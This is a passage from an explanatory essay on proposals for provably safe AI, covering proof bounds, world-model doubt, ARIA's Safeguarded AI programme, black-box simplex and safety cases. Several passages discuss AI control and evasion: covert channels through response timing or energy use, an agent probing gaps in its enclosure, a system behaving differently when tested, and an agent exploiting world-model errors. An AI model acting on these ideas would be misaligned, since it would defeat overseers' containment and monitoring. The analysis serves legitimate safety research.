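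She still needs some initial confidence in strict perfection. If she believes only that the pfd is probably below 10⁻⁶, the quasi-perfect systems might all have pfds just below that limit and the others just above it, and no realistic number of tests could tell them apart. An impossibility proof gives her a basis for that initial confidence that a proof with a positive ε does not.

### When operation cannot serve as a test

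These guarantees hold only if future demands resemble past ones. Suppose the reactor has a clean record of 1,000 insertions in warm coolant, and the next 1,000 will be in cold coolant. An imperfect controller might work every time in warm coolant and fail every time in cold. The record then adds nothing, and with θ = 90% the guarantee falls from 97.4% back to 90%. Even the 90% holds only if the proof and the doubts considered in setting θ covered cold coolant. A change only in how often each kind of demand occurs is less serious, because it can change an imperfect system's pfd but can't make a perfect system fail.

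A new version of the controller starts with no record. So does a system that has failed once, because θ drops to zero and the worst case then allows any pfd. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a strength, since engineers do withdraw a supposedly faultless product after a failure until they find the cause. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. This benefit depends on the fleet surviving its failures. Aviation rules help by requiring that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.

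If the first failure would be a catastrophe, running the system is not an acceptable way to test it. Before the first demand, the guaranteed probability of success is only θ, so an assessor with a 10% doubt may be accepting up to a 10% chance of disaster on that demand. To bring the guaranteed risk on the next demand below one in a billion, she would need about 41 million demands without failure if θ = 90%, or 3.7 million if θ = 99%, and people would be exposed to the danger throughout. If a failure would also kill everyone who could record it, survivors would see a clean record whether or not the system could fail. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this gap in the cosmic-ray argument.

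Engineers can sometimes build up an operating record in conditions where failures do no harm. For example, they could run the reactor's controller on a core with too little fuel to reach 560 degrees. They would then have to show that this core places the same demands on the controller as a full core does, even though a full core heats up differently.

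## Proposals for AI systems with guaranteed safety

The reactor controller does one task, and engineers can time its rod's movement. Dalrymple and colleagues want similar proofs for AI systems with much broader tasks, such as self-driving cars, household robots, machines that make DNA to order, and an AI that designs climate interventions. The world models for these systems would have to describe traffic, homes, human biology and the atmosphere, so δ and h will probably matter far more than the proof bound.

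### Planning for a wrong world model

Dalrymple and colleagues expect some of a world model's assumptions to hold only part of the time, so they want the model to represent where each part applies and how uncertain it is. They also rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data |
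| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A machine-learned distribution over causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that someone has formally verified as sound simplifications of physical law |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

The levels don't measure δ, because they assume that each kind of model has been built successfully. A level 3 model that experts audited badly could be worse than a level 1 simulator with a long, good record. A system can also mix levels. If it uses level 5 for its sensors and a lower level for social behaviour, most of the doubt will come from the model of social behaviour. Even a perfect model of physics would leave some doubt, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on the state of human cells,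 which someone has to infer from data.

People are especially hard to model. If the proof has to hold for every action in a set of things a person might do, enlarging the set lowers δ but makes the proof harder. For example, if the set includes pedestrians jumping out from behind any parked car at any moment, nobody can prove that a car driving at normal speed will never hit one.

The proposals also include monitoring the system for signs that the model of the world is wrong. If such signs appear, a trustworthy backup takes over, because switching the system off can be dangerous, as it would be for the controller of a moving car. Another option is to approve the system for a limited time, after which it stops unless someone verifies it again.

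The time limit helps only if the new verification catches errors. In the earlier example, a model with a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step had about a 37% chance of staying right for 1,000 steps. If engineers split that run into 100 approvals of ten steps each, the model has a 99% chance of staying right during any one approval. But the chance that all 100 go well is still about 37%, unless the checks between them reveal that the model has gone wrong.

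The *Singapore Consensus*, by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It uses the phrase "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". The 100% corresponds to ε = 0, and "given specified assumptions" leaves δ out of the guarantee. Song and colleagues also distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the system meet people's needs.

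Proponents of guaranteed safety hope to verify both an AI model and the things around it, such as code the AI has written, the software that connects it to its tools, and the measures that contain it. These surrounding parts are easier to verify than the behaviour of a frontier model.

### Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA described the goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI.

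ARIA has since cancelled Technical Area 2, the part of the programme meant to support a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page. ARIA (2025) explains that, shortly before applications closed, the programme's leaders thought they would probably not select any team. Judging by the last four or five frontier models, they expected many of the capabilities they had planned to fund to arrive soon anyway.

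According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the programme now focuses on a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance and on showing its value in cybersecurity. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. Ammann recalls in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original 2024 thesis was meant to show that frontier AI could have real economic impact in business- and safety-critical domains.

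The move to cybersecurity should make δ easier to estimate, because a program's surroundings are mostly other programs and machines built to a written design. But most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems were in the code connecting those systems to the network and disk, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. If ARIA's forecast is right, AI will make models and proofs much easier to write, but someone will still have to compare the models with the world.

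Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper with Dalrymple, has proposed having an AI learn the world model. In this proposal, known as Scientist AI, a neural network would learn P(T | D), the probability of each theory T given the data D, instead of committing to one theory. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that many machine learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations, and that a distribution over theories solves this problem in principle. A cautious system can refuse to take an action when plausible theories disagree about whether the action is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues place the approach at level 2, or level 4 if the model passes further checks.

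P(T | D) is usually too hard to calculate exactly, so the network approximates it, and more training should bring it closer to the exact answer. This reduces the error in the calculation, but the list of theories may still be wrong. In the earlier rod example, the exact probabilities for two rod speeds contained no information about jams. A network that can express theories as programs has a far longer list, which should lower δ, but its convergence doesn't show by how much.

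### Dickson's objections and Ammann's answers

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) responds in particular to Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

Dickson argues that any proof will be about a severely simplified and uncertain model of the world, and will probably cover only short periods. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers formally verified its software, but their guarantee covered only the program's internal design, not the landing itself or a short circuit that could have made the program fail anyway. Dickson adds that a physical model needs detailed data about the system's starting state, and that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine is the one described in the proof.

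Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that the model only has to be sound, not exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. For the same reason, it doesn't need complete data about the starting state. The reactor proof applies as long as the core starts somewhere inside the safe region. For the buyer, she suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular machine, though the buyer must still trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

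Her reply is logically correct and matches the earlier definition of an adequate model. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can build a model broad enough to be sound but narrow enough to prove something useful.

Dickson and Ammann disagree about how much biology a safety proof would have to model. Dickson claims that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating the whole human body. Ammann says it would be enough to check every protein the virus can make against every protein on the surface of human cells, because the virus can't infect anyone if no pair lets it into a cell. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution.

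This is a much smaller task than simulating a body, but it still requires a reliable model of how the proteins interact. Hatfield-Dodds says the biological modelling these proposals need would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A test for viral entry would also miss toxic chemicals, which Dalrymple and colleagues want their DNA screening to stop.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the Dalrymple paper, proposes something simpler in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and a proof would show that the machine can't make anything else. The proof would need a model of the machine but not of the human body. The uncertainty about biology would then be in the specification, because the board may list a dangerous sequence. Researchers would also have to wait for the board to approve each new sequence.

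Ammann describes an arrangement called *black-box simplex* to address the worry about short periods. An advanced controller runs the machine while software keeps checking whether a simpler baseline controller could still bring the machine back to safety. If two more steps would make that impossible, the baseline controller takes over. In the reactor, an AI could move the rod in any way that kept the core cool enough for the baseline controller to recover.

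The software has to predict only two steps ahead, starting from a fresh measurement each time, so small errors have little time to accumulate. If the prediction drifts by 0.1 degrees per step, it is wrong by 0.2 degrees after two steps but could be wrong by 100 degrees after a thousand. But a permanent error in the model can matter even over two steps. If the rod takes two units of time instead of one, the software will wrongly conclude that the ordinary controller can recover from 547.92 degrees, and the core will reach about 552. Black-box simplex therefore reduces the part of δ that grows with the length of the prediction, but not the doubt about fixed facts that both controllers rely on.

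### Which number each side disputes

Much of the argument becomes clearer if we sort it by the inputs to the formula for P(harm).

| Input | Sceptics | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Proof bound (ε) | Advocates promise a failure rate of zero | A bound above zero is also acceptable |
| Model doubt (δ) | Models of bodies, minds and societies will be too rough, and the machine may not match its proof | A sound model needn't be exact, AI can help people write it, and cryptography can tie the proof to the machine |
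| Harm if the model is inadequate (h) | Monitoring is sensible, but a real guarantee would make it unnecessary | Monitors and backup controllers can prevent harm when the model fails |
| Risk without the proof (r) | Other safety work would do more, and restricted AI can't compete with unrestricted AI | Tests can't cover every situation, and every other approach also relies on assumptions |

The dispute about ε matters least, since δh will probably make up most of the risk. Dickson says that most advocates want to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that the approach doesn't rely on this, since the specification can itself include probabilities of harm. Ammann makes the same point, and both describe the Dalrymple paper correctly.

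In a reply to Ammann's post, a commenter who appears to be Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be entirely pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", which suggests that δ is zero, but not of the design. A monitor can reduce the risk as long as δ is above zero, and Ammann recommends one because the model may be wrong.

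Dickson and Ammann disagree most about δ, but neither gives a figure for it. Dalrymple and colleagues give two general reasons to think good enough models are possible. One is that to be dangerous in the most worrying ways, an AI must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires an accurate picture of the world. But a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do, while the AI needs to predict only what happens along its own plan. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

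Their other reason is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes these explicit. This is true, and explicit assumptions are easier to check, but strategies can rely on very different assumptions. The argument that a reactor core contains too little fuel to overheat relies on three facts about heat and fuel, whereas a proof about an AI that gives financial advice would rely on a great many facts about people. The fact that every strategy relies on beliefs doesn't establish that δ is small in either case.

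Defenders of safety proofs have some good evidence against relying on evaluations instead. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspections presumably helped too. The theories were never exact, so bridges support the view that an imperfect model can prevent a lot of harm. However, bridge builders had many collapses to learn from, and nobody wants to learn about highly capable AI through repeated failures.

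### A grid battery and an office agent

Ammann thinks the approach suits fields with solid science and no dominant chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She and Dickson largely agree about chatbots. The sceptical reply to her post criticises advocates for citing narrow, well-understood systems when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are important. The inputs can differ greatly between these two kinds of system.

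Suppose an AI controller charges and discharges a large battery on an electricity grid. Harm here means a fire, and a proof shows that the cells never get hot enough to catch fire. Engineers can measure how fast the cells heat up and how well the fans cool them. A company running 1,000 identical batteries through one cycle a day would complete 46,050 cycles in about seven weeks. If no cycle departs from the model, the engineers can claim with 99% confidence that fewer than one cycle in 10,000 does. The chance that any one battery departs from the model over a year is then at most about 3.6%. The engineers would have to repeat the test in other seasons, and all the batteries may share a flaw that takes years to appear, so a range of 1% to 5% for δ seems reasonable.

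The engineers can also study h directly by disconnecting a fan or miscalibrating a thermometer in a test yard and seeing whether a separate cut-off prevents a fire. If the cut-off works for all 459 faults they try, they can put the chance of a fire after such a fault below 1%, again with 99% confidence. A range of 0.2% to 2% allows for some faults they didn't think to try.

Suppose an AI agent handles a company's email, purchases and contracts, and deals with 100 people a day. Harm here means causing someone a serious injury or a ruinous loss. If the world model is wrong in a relevant way about one dealing in 10,000, independently each time, the chance that it stays adequate for all 36,500 dealings in a year is about 2.6%. To reduce δ to 5%, the error rate would have to be below about 1.4 in a million, and demonstrating that would take around 3.3 million dealings without such an error.

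A popular agent might reach that number quickly, but somebody would have to judge whether each dealing was clean. People also change their behaviour in response to AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Song and colleagues point out that a car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. Past dealings are therefore a poor sample of future ones, and δ could easily be anywhere from 50% to nearly 100%.

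For the agent, h is even harder to estimate. Most wrong predictions about people are harmless, as when a supplier turns out to be ruder than expected. But nobody can deliberately endanger customers to measure how often an error leads to injury. If the developers trained the agent against the world model, it may also have learned to exploit the model's errors, like the policies that relied on the faulty pump. The value of h could reasonably be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%.

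These figures are illustrative, and both examples assume a proof bound of 10⁻⁶ per year:

| | Grid battery | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for δ | Physical measurements and repeated cycles | Past dealings with people who may change |
| Evidence for h | Deliberate faults in a test yard | Incident records and judgement |
| δ over a year | 1% to 5% | 50% to 100% |
| h | 0.2% to 2% | 0.1% to 50% |
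| Combined risk per year | 0.002% to 0.1% | 0.05% to 50% |

If each system had a 1% yearly risk without a proof, the battery's proof would reduce its risk at least tenfold, and perhaps almost 500-fold. The agent's proof might reduce its risk twentyfold, or the risk might become fifty times higher. It would rise that much only if training against the model made the agent worse or people removed other safeguards.

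### Restricting what an agent can do

Developers could try to make the agent more like the battery by restricting it. To guard against an AI that hides something dangerous inside an apparently safe solution, Ammann would require a proof that the solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI could then either give that answer or decline, so each use would convey at most one bit of information. The world model would no longer need to predict how people react to whatever the AI might write.

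The restriction adds its own assumptions. One commenter on Ammann's post points out that an AI could also send information through the time it takes to answer or the energy it uses. In 2026, several AI developers found that test environments they had assumed to be isolated were not. A capable agent, unlike a battery, might also look for gaps in its enclosure. Doubt about isolation therefore belongs in δ for any proof that an AI can't get out.

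Monitoring is also harder for a general agent. Song and colleagues cite Ashby's law from cybernetics, under which a control system must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls to guarantee safety. A thermal cut-off can protect a battery because it only has to detect heat. To recognise every harmful email, a monitor might have to understand people about as well as the agent does, and it could then share the agent's blind spots.

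Restrictions also limit what the AI can be used for. Another commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work would be left if people used such AIs only where someone can verify that a solution is correct and unique. If very little would be left, companies will probably use unrestricted agents for everything else, and the proofs won't reduce the risk from those agents. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects to replacing generally capable AI with formally verified tools because he considers the tools uncompetitive.

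### What developers' safety cases should state

Dalrymple and colleagues think that, above some level of risk, developers should have to show that their AI is safe. To support a figure for overall risk, a safety case would need to list its assumptions, the probability that each fails, and the probability of harm if it does. The usual definition of a safety case doesn't require either of these probabilities. Song and colleagues call quantitative risk assessment for AI an important open area of research.

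They also explain that people often define risk thresholds by measurable indicators, such as the results of model evaluations. An evaluation result doesn't account for the chance that the evaluation's own assumptions are false. Dalrymple and colleagues warn, for instance, that a system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently in use. Barrett and colleagues' estimates implied low confidence in a frontier AI safety case, which suggests that such estimates can reveal weaknesses that would stay hidden in a purely verbal argument.

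According to Ammann, in 2025 the leading AI companies didn't yet have concrete plans for the level of capability that her approach targets. They expected to have a better idea of what to do by the time their systems reached it, and some had promised to pause if they didn't.

Suppose a developer claims that a test is safe because the AI can't reach the internet. If there is a 5% chance that it can, and a 2% chance that it then causes serious harm, the test carries a 0.1% risk of serious harm. A regulator who is told only that the environment is isolated can't tell whether the developer would put the chance of internet access at 5% or 0.05%, or whether anyone has estimated the chance of harm if the AI gets access.
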